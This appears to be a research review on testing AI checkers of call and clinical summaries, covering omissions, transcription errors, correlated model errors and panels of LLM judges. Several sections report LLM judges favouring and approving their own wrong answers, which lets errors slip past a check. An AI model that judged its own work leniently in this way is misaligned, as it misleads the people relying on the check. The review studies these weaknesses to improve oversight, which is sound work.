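*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from medicine. The Johns Hopkins University team tested whether three models could tell complete chatbot answers to medical questions from incomplete ones. When one complete and one incomplete answer were chosen at random, the chance that a model scored the incomplete one worse ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Clinicians using these scores would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Detailed scoring guides and worked examples made the models flag more answers but did not help them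 tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

This supports the finding that changing the instructions mostly changes how often a judge flags something. It isn't a direct replication, because the study did not test added statements and its judges, who had no transcript, had to work out from medical knowledge what an answer should have included.

### Who decides what belongs in the summary?

Fox and colleagues tested whether facts from the transcript appeared in the note, which they acknowledge is stricter than testing whether the note is adequate. Some of the omissions the judges missed may therefore be details that a sensible clinician would leave out. But this can't explain all the misses, because 151 of the 293 removed facts were graded as critical, and the strongest ordinary judge still scored only 0.68 on those.

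Judges and clinicians can also agree that an answer is incomplete but disagree about what is missing. When both called an answer incomplete in the study by DeLucia and colleagues, the judge identified the clinician's main concern only 24.6% of the time. In 30.2% of cases the two named entirely different gaps. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen, while the judge wanted a list of symptoms and conditions that would make exercise unsafe. A system that revised the answer using the judge's explanation would not have added the warning the clinician wanted.

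The same study shows that how well a checklist works depends on what it contains. On one of the two sets of questions, when a model wrote its own checklist for each question and then checked the answer against it, the results were no better than chance. By contrast, the jury of models in the hospital study by Grolleau and colleagues did well when physicians had chosen the facts to check for. Choosing the facts seems to be harder than checking for them.

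For some calls, an organisation could choose part of the list in advance. A nurse advice line might require every summary to record allergies, current medicines and the final advice. A fixed list would catch the missing penicillin reaction, but it couldn't include whatever was unusual about a particular call.

*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a model that learned the list from hospital summaries written by clinicians, based on which details from a patient's record they tended to include. The system then checks whether an AI-written summary covers those details. In a blinded review, clinicians confirmed omissions it had found. An organisation with years of staff-written call notes could try the same approach, although the model would also learn to ignore anything staff habitually left out.

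## What if the call is very long or its transcript is wrong?

To check a claim, a model has to find the relevant parts of the transcript, which gets harder as calls get longer. Those parts also have to match what people said on the call. A checker can judge a passage correctly and still give the wrong verdict if it chose the wrong passage or the passage contains transcription errors.

### Finding evidence in an hour of speech

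In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026), the simulated consultations averaged 2,226 words in 14.3 minutes. At that pace, an hour-long call would have about 9,300 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Many current models accept 200,000 tokens or more, so the whole call fits easily. It is unclear whether a model uses every part of the transcript equally well.

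Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested how text length affects fact-checking, using five open models and claims drawn mostly from Wikipedia. They put the evidence for each claim at one of eleven points in a filler text about llamas and varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer and was lowest when the evidence was somewhere in the middle.

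When the evidence was 70% of the way through the text, Llama 3.1 70B judged 83% of claims correctly with 2,000 tokens of text but only 64% with 8,000, one of the steepest drops. It scored 62% with no evidence, using what it had learned in training, so the evidence barely helped in the longer text. The newer Qwen3-32B scored between 77% and 82% with the evidence in the same position, whatever the text's length.

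Larger models also seem to lose less accuracy when the source is long. In *LC-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o judged 83% of sentences correctly with sources of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 80% with sources of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The accuracy of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65% to 57%.

None of these experiments used calls. A model can easily ignore a passage on an unrelated subject, but most of a phone call is about the same few subjects, so irrelevant turns may be more distracting. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) is the closest work because it included meeting transcripts. It found that training models on longer sources made them better at checking claims, but it did not vary the length of the meetings being checked.

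The alternative is to search for a few passages relevant to each claim, as in the claim-by-claim method described earlier. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) uses a common version of this method. For each summary sentence, the software finds the source sentences closest in meaning, adds the sentences on either side, scores each passage separately and keeps the highest score.

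This method fails when the evidence for a claim is spread over distant turns. Suppose a caller says in minute 4 that she takes two paracetamol tablets at a time and in minute 31 that she takes them four times a day. The summary line "Takes eight paracetamol tablets a day" is correct, but neither passage supports that figure alone. Keeping the highest score doesn't help, because the method never checks the line against both passages together.

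Adding surrounding text changes the scores considerably. When Mujahid and colleagues widened each passage from one sentence to five, one scoring model's average for the same summaries of court judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64. The summaries had no human labels, so the higher scores may not be more accurate. But a pass mark chosen for short passages would not suit longer ones.

For an hour-long call, giving a strong model the whole transcript looks like the better choice if the organisation can afford it. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes a fact-checking system that gave its model up to 60,000 characters of source text, about as much as an hour of speech. The system beat a more elaborate baseline that worked with single sentences. Its developers mainly credit the extra text, but they also used a very recent model.

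### When a later turn corrects an earlier one

As the ibuprofen example showed, a search can return the nurse's suggestion but miss the turn where she withdrew it. A model given the whole transcript has both turns but may still rely on the wrong one.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models texts in which a value changed several times and asked for the current one. In one test, 331 of the 333 wrong answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B were values that had been correct earlier. The researchers could usually still detect the current value in the model's internal state, which suggests that the model had encoded the update but failed to use it.

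Repeating the old value can make this worse, even in a correction. In another test, each dialogue included a reminder that the old value was out of date. Moving the reminder closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case. A nurse who ends a call with "so forget what I said about ibuprofen" could therefore confuse a small checker.

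The strongest models failed only on much harder material. Guo and colleagues gave them warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though it ran out of space on nine others. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. A phone call contains far fewer changes than these logs, so these models should usually handle one withdrawn suggestion.

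Conditional statements may be harder. When operations in a log took effect only after a later line confirmed them, Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the log stated each effect where it happened. The sample is small, but calls often include conditions that are settled later. For example, an agent might offer a refund "if my manager approves it" and get the approval twenty minutes later.

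A model can also have difficulty correcting its first interpretation of a request. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro short writing, planning and coding tasks. It completed 50.0% of them when the clarification came first and 42.8% when it followed an ambiguous request. The researchers argue that the model often adds a clarification to its first interpretation instead of replacing that interpretation.

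These studies asked models to answer questions or complete tasks, not to check summaries. When a model checks a summary, the outdated value also appears in the claim, as in "Advised ibuprofen". None of the studies tested whether that makes the model more likely to accept the claim. A designer could avoid the risk by first asking the model what the nurse's final advice about painkillers was, then comparing its answer with the summary.

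### A faithful summary of a misheard call

In the two invented examples below, the summary matches the transcript perfectly but is wrong about the call.

| What happened | Transcript | Summary | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client offers a creditor fifteen pounds a month | "I can do fifty a month" | "Client offered £50 a month" | Supported |
| A caller says "it's a kidney infection" | The same words, labelled as the nurse's | "Nurse said it was a kidney infection" | Supported |

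In the first case, exact rules would find the 50 and an entailment model would find a clear match. The checker could also penalise a correct summary. If the summariser worked out from the client's budget that she must have said fifteen, the checker could flag "£15" because it contradicts the transcript.

The checker can catch a transcription error only if another part of the call conflicts with it. Suppose the transcript has "£50 a month" instead of £15, and the client adds, "so that's a hundred and eighty over the year". That total matches twelve payments of £15, but twelve payments of £50 would come to £600. A checker that compared the two statements could notice the problem, but one that retrieved only the passage best matching "£50 a month" would not.

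If the transcript attributes the caller's words to the professional, the caller's guess becomes a professional opinion. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) warns that speaker-labelling errors can turn a patient's complaint into a clinician's finding. A checker might notice if the software swapped the speakers throughout the call, because the "caller" would be asking all the medical questions, but a single swapped sentence is much harder to spot.

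### How often transcripts go wrong

Nolan and Burke measured both kinds of error in 12 consultations between medical students and actors playing patients. They compared automatic transcripts, which Google's NotebookLM produced in mid-2025, with a physician's manual transcript of each recording.

| Per consultation | Average |
|---|---|
| Words missing or replaced | 73 (3.3%) |
| Words added | 9 (0.4%) |
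| Word errors that changed the meaning | 19 |
| Errors in marking who was speaking | 15 (7.3% of turns) |
| Speaker errors that changed the meaning | 5 |
| Words assigned to the wrong person | 48 (2.2%) |

Even with an error rate of only 3.3%, 19 changes of meaning in 14 minutes would come to about 80 in an hour. Many of those would never reach a summary, and some would be trivial. But the patients, whose answers a summary most needs to get right, spoke only a quarter of the words and accounted for over half of the missing and replaced ones.

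Medical terms caused 8 of the 19 changes of meaning, and telling the model which terms to expect didn't help. About a fifth of all word errors occurred while people talked over each other. The researchers re-recorded six consultations with a better microphone and no overlapping speech, which reduced but did not eliminate the errors. The original recordings came from a ceiling microphone in an examination room, so error rates on a phone line could be higher or lower.

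A transcript's word error rate doesn't show how much damage the errors do. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared 298 misheard patient statements with the correct words. The statements came from 21 real follow-up calls conducted by an AI agent after cataract surgery and from 21 mock consultations. Word error rate was a poor guide to whether a mistake changed the clinicians' understanding of the patient. For example, turning "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding" changes only one word but reverses the meaning.

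An LLM judge in the study matched the clinicians' agreed ratings of clinical impact in 90% of 50 test cases. But it had the correct transcript for comparison, which a checker on a live service doesn't have. An organisation could use such a judge to choose a speech recogniser, but not to find errors in new calls.

### Words that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers can also invent text. In 2024, researchers used Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful.

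Whisper is still widely used, and its current hallucination rate depends heavily on the audio. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings without any speech. It wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of background room noise and 97.0% of 600 music clips. This matters for any service that keeps recording while callers are on hold.

Invented text is much rarer when people are talking. In a search of real recordings, Zolkepli found clear failures in 0.39% of clips from company conference calls and 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones. These figures count only long repetitions and words transcribed where a separate detector found no voice. They would miss an invented sentence in the middle of real speech, so the true rates are probably higher.

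Newer recognisers have the same weakness. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise, and FunASR did so for 29.3%.

A service can remove silence and hold music before transcription, but a recogniser trained to output nothing when no one is speaking may also drop real speech. One version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered 41.1% of phrases that someone had spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli did better on both measures (2.4% and 82.7%) by retraining Whisper on clips without speech and on computer-generated speech containing the phrases it tends to invent.

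### Ten versions of the same sentence

Transcript errors can severely limit a checker, as the insurance-call system at Infinitus shows. During calls, its software collected the wrong value for 10.8% of agents' names, 12.9% of reference numbers and 9.8% of group numbers. Typical transcript errors included "Rina" for "Sabrina" and a long number with a missing zero.

Qamar and colleagues trained a model to read ten candidate transcripts of an utterance and write one corrected version. They created the training examples by giving another model the value a human reviewer had confirmed and having it choose and correct the best candidate. An organisation therefore needs a stock of calls reviewed by people to copy this method.

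Gemini 1.5 then extracted each value again from the corrected transcripts, and the system approved the value if the two answers matched. Correction raised the average share of correct values that the system approved from 37.5% to 42.0%, and about 98% of approved values were right with or without it. This saved reviewers some work, but most correct values still went to a person.

Correcting the transcript did not help every design. When Gemini only had to say whether a given name was right, it approved 84.7% of correct names with the original transcript and 80.1% with the corrected one.

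The table applies the published rates to 1,000 agents' names, of which 108 are wrong. This assumes that the overall error rate also holds for the test calls.

| Method | Correct names approved, out of 892 | Wrong names approved, out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judges the name, corrected transcript | 891 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 extracts the name again, original transcript | 407 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 extracts the name again, corrected transcript | 426 | 10 |
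| Gemini 1.5 extracts the name again, audio | 107 | 2 |

The first method has the highest F1 in the paper for names, but it would approve nearly three-quarters of the wrong ones. F1 here measures how well a method approves correct values, which make up most of the data. For high-stakes calls, extracting the value from scratch is much safer, though it leaves more for people to review.

### Checking against the audio

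A checker can work from the recording instead of the transcript, but the results so far are mixed. At Infinitus, Gemini approved 38.8% of correct reference numbers from audio, compared with 29.6% from the original transcript. With names it did far worse, as the table shows. Its wrong approvals also resembled the speech recogniser's mistakes, such as a missing digit or a common name in place of a rare one. The audio experiments cost about $260 in model fees, compared with $20 for Gemini with text.

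Gemini 1.5 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested five audio-capable models on spoken news items, some with altered facts. When given audio, none did better than a program that always gives the most common answer. But the models had no original article to compare with, so their task was much harder than checking a summary against a recording.

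People can also check the summary against the audio, which would be practical if each important claim linked to the right few seconds of the recording. But *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) points out that seeing a transcript can influence what listeners think they hear. A reviewer who has just read "fifty" may hear "fifty" even if the speaker said something else, so it would be better to play the clip before reading the transcript.

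### A second recogniser and confidence marks

Running a second speech recogniser is another way to find doubtful words. Nolan and Burke compared recognisers on two consultations to choose their software. NotebookLM got 4.0% of words wrong, AssemblyAI 10.4% and Otter.ai 18.5%. But AssemblyAI was better at identifying the speakers, so a recogniser that gets more words wrong can still add useful information.

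At those error rates, NotebookLM and AssemblyAI would disagree on more than 150 words in a consultation of about 15 minutes. No reviewer could check every disagreement, so the comparison would have to focus on numbers, drug names and words such as "not". The second recogniser can also make the same mistakes as the first, especially since several newer systems were trained on Whisper transcripts.

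Many speech recognisers can also give a confidence score for each word. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) recommends passing low-confidence words on to whoever checks the text. Otherwise, if a recogniser writes "hypotension" (low blood pressure) for "hypertension" (high blood pressure), the summariser will put the error in a fluent sentence that hides the uncertainty.

In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) found that signals from inside the speech recogniser Whisper were better than a language model's judgement at detecting text that Whisper had invented when transcribing real speech. But an organisation that buys transcription as an online service may not have access to those signals, and a recogniser can be confident and wrong. If it transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty" on a poor line, the signals might not flag the error.

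### Reading numbers back

The simplest remedy is for the adviser to repeat important details in a different form, for example "fifteen pounds, that's one five". If the speech recogniser writes "fifty pounds, that's one five", the transcript contradicts itself, and a checker with only the text can flag it. The client can also correct the adviser during the call, whereas during later checks, nobody who knows the right answer is available.

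Infinitus already uses this kind of repetition. In its prompt, it instructs the model to go by the word rather than the letter when an agent spells something out, so "C like Tango" becomes T. In one of the prompt's examples, an agent gives her name as "Jasmine" but spells it J-A-S-M-I-N, and the model should reject the spelling with an E.

None of these studies measured how many errors reading back prevents, and it protects only the details the call-taker thinks to repeat. It takes only a few seconds per detail, so an organisation could require it in the call script for doses, sums of money, dates and allergies.

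## Does using a different model make the check independent?

The model that checks a summary can make the same mistake as the model that wrote it, even if an organisation chose models from different companies to make this less likely. Both models work from the same transcript, so they inherit its errors. With a perfect transcript, they can still misread the same passage in the same way.

### Working out the overlap

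Suppose two models judge the same claims about a call. The first accepts 10% of the false claims, and the second accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, only 10% × 5% = 0.5% of the false claims would get past both models.

That multiplication is valid only if a false claim that fools one model is no more likely than any other to fool the second. In practice, some false claims are harder to detect than others. "Takes warfarin" could mislead any model because "warfarin" appears in the transcript, but both models should easily reject "Takes insulin."

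The correction uses the correlation between the two models' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and rises as the models fail on more of the same claims. The covariance of two yes-or-no events is the rate at which both happen, minus the product of their separate rates. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)), gives the correlation. Rearranging this gives the rate at which both models accept a false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates:

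both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims, the first term is 0.5%, the rate if their errors were independent. The two square roots multiply to about 0.065, so a ρ of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points. Both models then accept about 2.5% of false claims, five times the independent rate. The total can't exceed 5%, because the second model accepts only 5% of false claims.

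The overlap looks worse if we consider only the false claims that the first model accepted. The second model misses 5% of all false claims, but about 25% of these. A validation agent is in a similar position, since the false claims it sees are ones that a summariser has already got wrong.

### Models from different families

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured this overlap in pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families (series of related models, such as Llama or Qwen). The claims came from five datasets and ranged from short facts, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", to statements about a passage or a review.

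To compare families, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity instead of its written answers. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

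Correlation made so little difference because it accounts for only about half of joint acceptance. The rest is p₁p₂, the product of the two models' error rates. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, varying far more than it did between families.

Choosing the two models whose errors are least correlated could make the check worse. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, that pair jointly accepted 12.8% of false claims, compared with 6.3% for the best pair. Its models were less accurate, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

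Joint acceptance fell from 13.3% with the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers to 9.1% with the first type of probe, almost entirely because the probe made fewer errors. Its errors were at least as correlated as those in the ordinary answers.

Both models in each pair judged fixed claims that neither had written, so applying these results to a model that checks another model's summary is an inference. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that the two models' errors may be more correlated when one judges text the other generated. If so, the checking model would catch fewer errors than their figures imply.

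### A test with opposite claims

Measuring joint acceptance normally requires an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test that works without one. It uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for the rate of joint acceptance.

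In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false one. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those, both also accept the true claim, so the test finds 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. The test misses these errors because the answers are consistent, and without an answer key they look the same as correct ones.

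The test could also miss the invented note, because it finds nothing wrong if both models accept "The caller takes warfarin" and reject "The caller does not take warfarin". Models ordinarily lean towards answering "yes", so they contradict themselves more often. When that tendency was removed, the test found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

The test only works if exactly one claim in the pair is true, but in a call both can be. If a nurse suggests ibuprofen at one point and advises against it at another, "The nurse suggested ibuprofen" and "The nurse advised against ibuprofen" are both true, so a model can accept both without making an error.

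### The same wrong answers

Different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models in a second dataset, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

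Two models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often than two from different companies. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Choosing models from different companies can therefore fail to make the check independent. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

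The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key to grade other models. This made less accurate models look better than they were, because the judge model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially large for some models from the judge's own company.

These questions tested what the models knew, whereas a validation agent can consult a transcript. That should reduce shared errors, and *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured by how much. The study gave three small models from different families a mix of true claims and false ones made by changing a number.

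| How the three models judged | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, majority verdict | 43% | 58% |
| From memory, all three must accept | 20% | 27% |
| With a reliable source text, majority verdict | 0% | 100% |

Requiring the models to agree helped much less than giving them the source, and it rejected most of the true claims. The final test was easy, though, because the source directly contradicted each altered number. A claim such as "Takes warfarin" would be a harder test. When Zhou and Lin tested scientific claims, the models' errors were still somewhat correlated even when the models had the source.

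### When a model checks its own output

The simplest set-up uses the same model to write and check the summary, in two separate queries. By 2024, researchers had found that LLM judges could recognise and favour their own news summaries. Early tests of this were flawed, since a model may prefer its own answer simply because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the judge's scores with separate reference judgements. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

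*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test in medicine. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from American clinicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so the answer's quality could not explain any difference between the two.

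All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own by almost three places. When the models ranked simulated consultations, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Showing the models which one had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions, so hiding the author's name would not remove the bias.

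Much of the preference may therefore come from something in the text itself, such as its style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story requirements. The selections had no writing style, and the preference disappeared when the judges were not told which model had made each one. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. An organisation should therefore leave such labels out of a checker's prompt, but this will not remove a preference for familiar writing.

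*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether models approve false claims, which is different from ranking one answer above another. Six small open models answered questions about medical images. The researchers collected the wrong answers and had every model judge all of them, again without saying which model had written each one.

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) raises the same concern about clinical text, where a GPT model could approve another GPT model's errors because neither can recognise them.

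When a model answered an image question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, the new answer repeated or was compatible with the old error 79% of the time. A check that asks a model for the nurse's final advice and compares its answer with the summary may therefore miss errors if the same model wrote the summary, because the model could misread the call the same way twice.

Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify the smallest visible difference between its answer and an alternative, then look for that difference without seeing either answer. This reversed 24% of the wrong approvals, but also 12% of the correct ones. For the invented call, the equivalent question would be "Who takes warfarin, the caller or her husband?" instead of "Is this claim correct?" Jin and colleagues did not test such questions on transcripts.

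### One model checking another's work

The best evidence for using a different family comes from a study in which one model actually checked what another had written. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used 37 models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. One model solved a problem, and a model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers measured the benefit of checking as follows:

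gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

The gain from a check is how much higher the share of correct solutions is among those the checker accepts than among all the model's solutions. If those shares were 80% and 70%, the gain would be 10 percentage points. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Checkers also accepted more wrong solutions when they tended to write solutions similar to those of the model they were checking.

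This supports using a different family more strongly than the study of fixed claims does. However, a strong model's own solutions contain fewer errors, so checking them can help less, which may explain part of the difference. The gains were also larger for mathematics and logic, where a checker can work through the steps, than for questions that depended on recalling facts. Checking a call summary differs from both because the checker has to interpret what people said.

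A checker from a different model family is little use if it is weak. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the steps of difficult mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker, marked most steps as correct and could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions, even though those models came from other companies. All three checkers caught the weaker model's errors more easily. If the same is true of summaries, upgrading the summariser may leave fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder for the existing checker to find.

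### How much a panel adds

In a panel, several models each give a verdict, and the majority usually determines the result. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. In two of the three main tests, the judges classified whether one short text supported another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a claim against a transcript. The answer key came from labels by 100 people per item.

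Kohli estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. On the main test r was 0.391, so five judges were worth almost 2 votes and nine were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

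| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of support and contradiction | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Second test of support and contradiction | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The panel was barely more accurate than its best member on the main test and less accurate on the other two. Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same model family than between judges from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

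The nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Many of the other items were more ambiguous, which could make the models look worse on the full set.

The judges were more reliable when they agreed. When all nine gave the same answer on the main test, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 37% for the majority answer when at least one disagreed. An organisation could use disagreement to decide which summaries a person should review first. It should not treat a unanimous pass as proof, because the judges' errors were not independent. Independent judges of that quality would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

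Other studies suggest that panels sometimes help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI to label products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Changing the model added more than changing the prompt. By contrast, none of the panels in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reliably beat the best single judge. When a specialised judging model made confident mistakes, a panel of three strong language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases.

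An organisation can only choose the best single judge if it knows which one that is, and finding out requires labelled examples. Without them, a panel of two or three judges gives some protection against choosing a poor one.

An organisation could send a summary for review if any judge on a panel flags it, rather than following the majority. An error would then escape only if every judge missed it, but there would be more false alarms. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong. That was about 2.5 times the rate that a standard calculation predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together, so an organisation has to count joint failures directly.

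Disagreement between judges can also mean that one is more lenient. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged unsupported statements in 25.5% of 1,000 summaries, while GPT-5.2 flagged none. Despite this disagreement, adding GPT-5.2 to a rule that flags a summary if either judge objects would have flagged no additional summaries. The formula for two models gives the same result. If one model accepts every false claim, its error rate is 100% and the correlation term is zero, so the two models both accept as many false claims as the other model accepts alone.

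### Choosing between accuracy and diversity

The next table applies the formula to several possible checkers, for a first model assumed to wrongly accept 10% of false claims. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 come from Gorbett and colleagues. The checkers' error rates are invented, and all the checkers are assumed to raise equally many false alarms.

| Second model | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
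|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Different family, more accurate | 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |

Halving the checker's error rate helps more than switching to an equally accurate model from another family. Switching is still worthwhile if the new checker accepts up to about 15% of false claims, compared with 10% for the old one, because the models' errors are less correlated.

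If two candidate checkers are about equally accurate on an organisation's own calls, the one from a different family than the summariser is the better choice. It will probably share fewer errors with the summariser, and it avoids any extra leniency a model shows towards its own work. If one candidate is clearly more accurate, it is usually the better choice, unless it is the same model that wrote the summary. The table doesn't cover that case because its correlations come from pairs of different models, but the odds that Jin and colleagues found suggest that a model shares far more errors with itself than with a different model.

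A different checking method may help even when a different model does not. Single-pass judges built on models from two companies both did poorly on omissions, and listing the facts first improved both. On the simulated billing calls, code that compares amounts and dates made different mistakes from language models. A debt-advice line that already uses a strong language model as its checker could therefore gain more from exact rules for payments and dates than from a second language model, and at much lower cost.

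## How can an organisation find out whether its checker works?

An organisation can test its checker on summaries with known errors, then have people review some of the summaries the checker passes in everyday use. Before doing either, it has to decide what counts as an error. That decision can affect the results more than the choice of model.

### The standard sets the error rate

As part of their count of scribe errors, Fox and colleagues measured how much the reviewing instructions affected the verdicts. A model had already listed 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of the notes. Claude Opus 5 judged these under two sets of instructions, using the same notes and transcripts each time. The strict instructions, used in the original count, told it to reject a suspected error whenever it could defend doing so. The lenient ones told it to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected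 before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable point.

| Reviewer | Instructions | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review upheld all 134 errors that the strict panel had upheld, and 889 more. Under the same strict instructions, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did. No outside answer key shows which rate is right.

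The standard also changed which types of error seemed common. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of the complaints that text was under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A clinic that relies on the "Allergies" heading might well prefer the lenient standard.

A vendor's single accuracy figure is hard to interpret because it depends on which errors the answer key counts. Suppose a checker finds the 134 errors that the panel upheld and nothing else. It detects 100% of the errors in an answer key that follows the strict standard, but only 13% of the 1,023 errors in a key based on the lenient review. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. Fox and colleagues mention a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of details, but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

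According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's guidance requires organisations that adopt scribes to obtain the supplier's error rate and keep auditing their own notes, but sets no standard for measuring that rate. A buyer should therefore ask for the error rate together with the written standard and reviewing prompts used to measure it. For a checker, the buyer also needs the detection rate for each type of error and the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

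### Clinicians' own notes are a poor answer key

Public collections of consultations often include notes written by clinicians, but these can't be assumed to be correct. For their study of omissions, Fox and colleagues had a model compare such notes with their transcripts. The model found at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understood or managed the patient's condition, in all 53 notes from a British collection and all 45 from an American one. The British notes averaged 10.7 each and the American ones 7.1.

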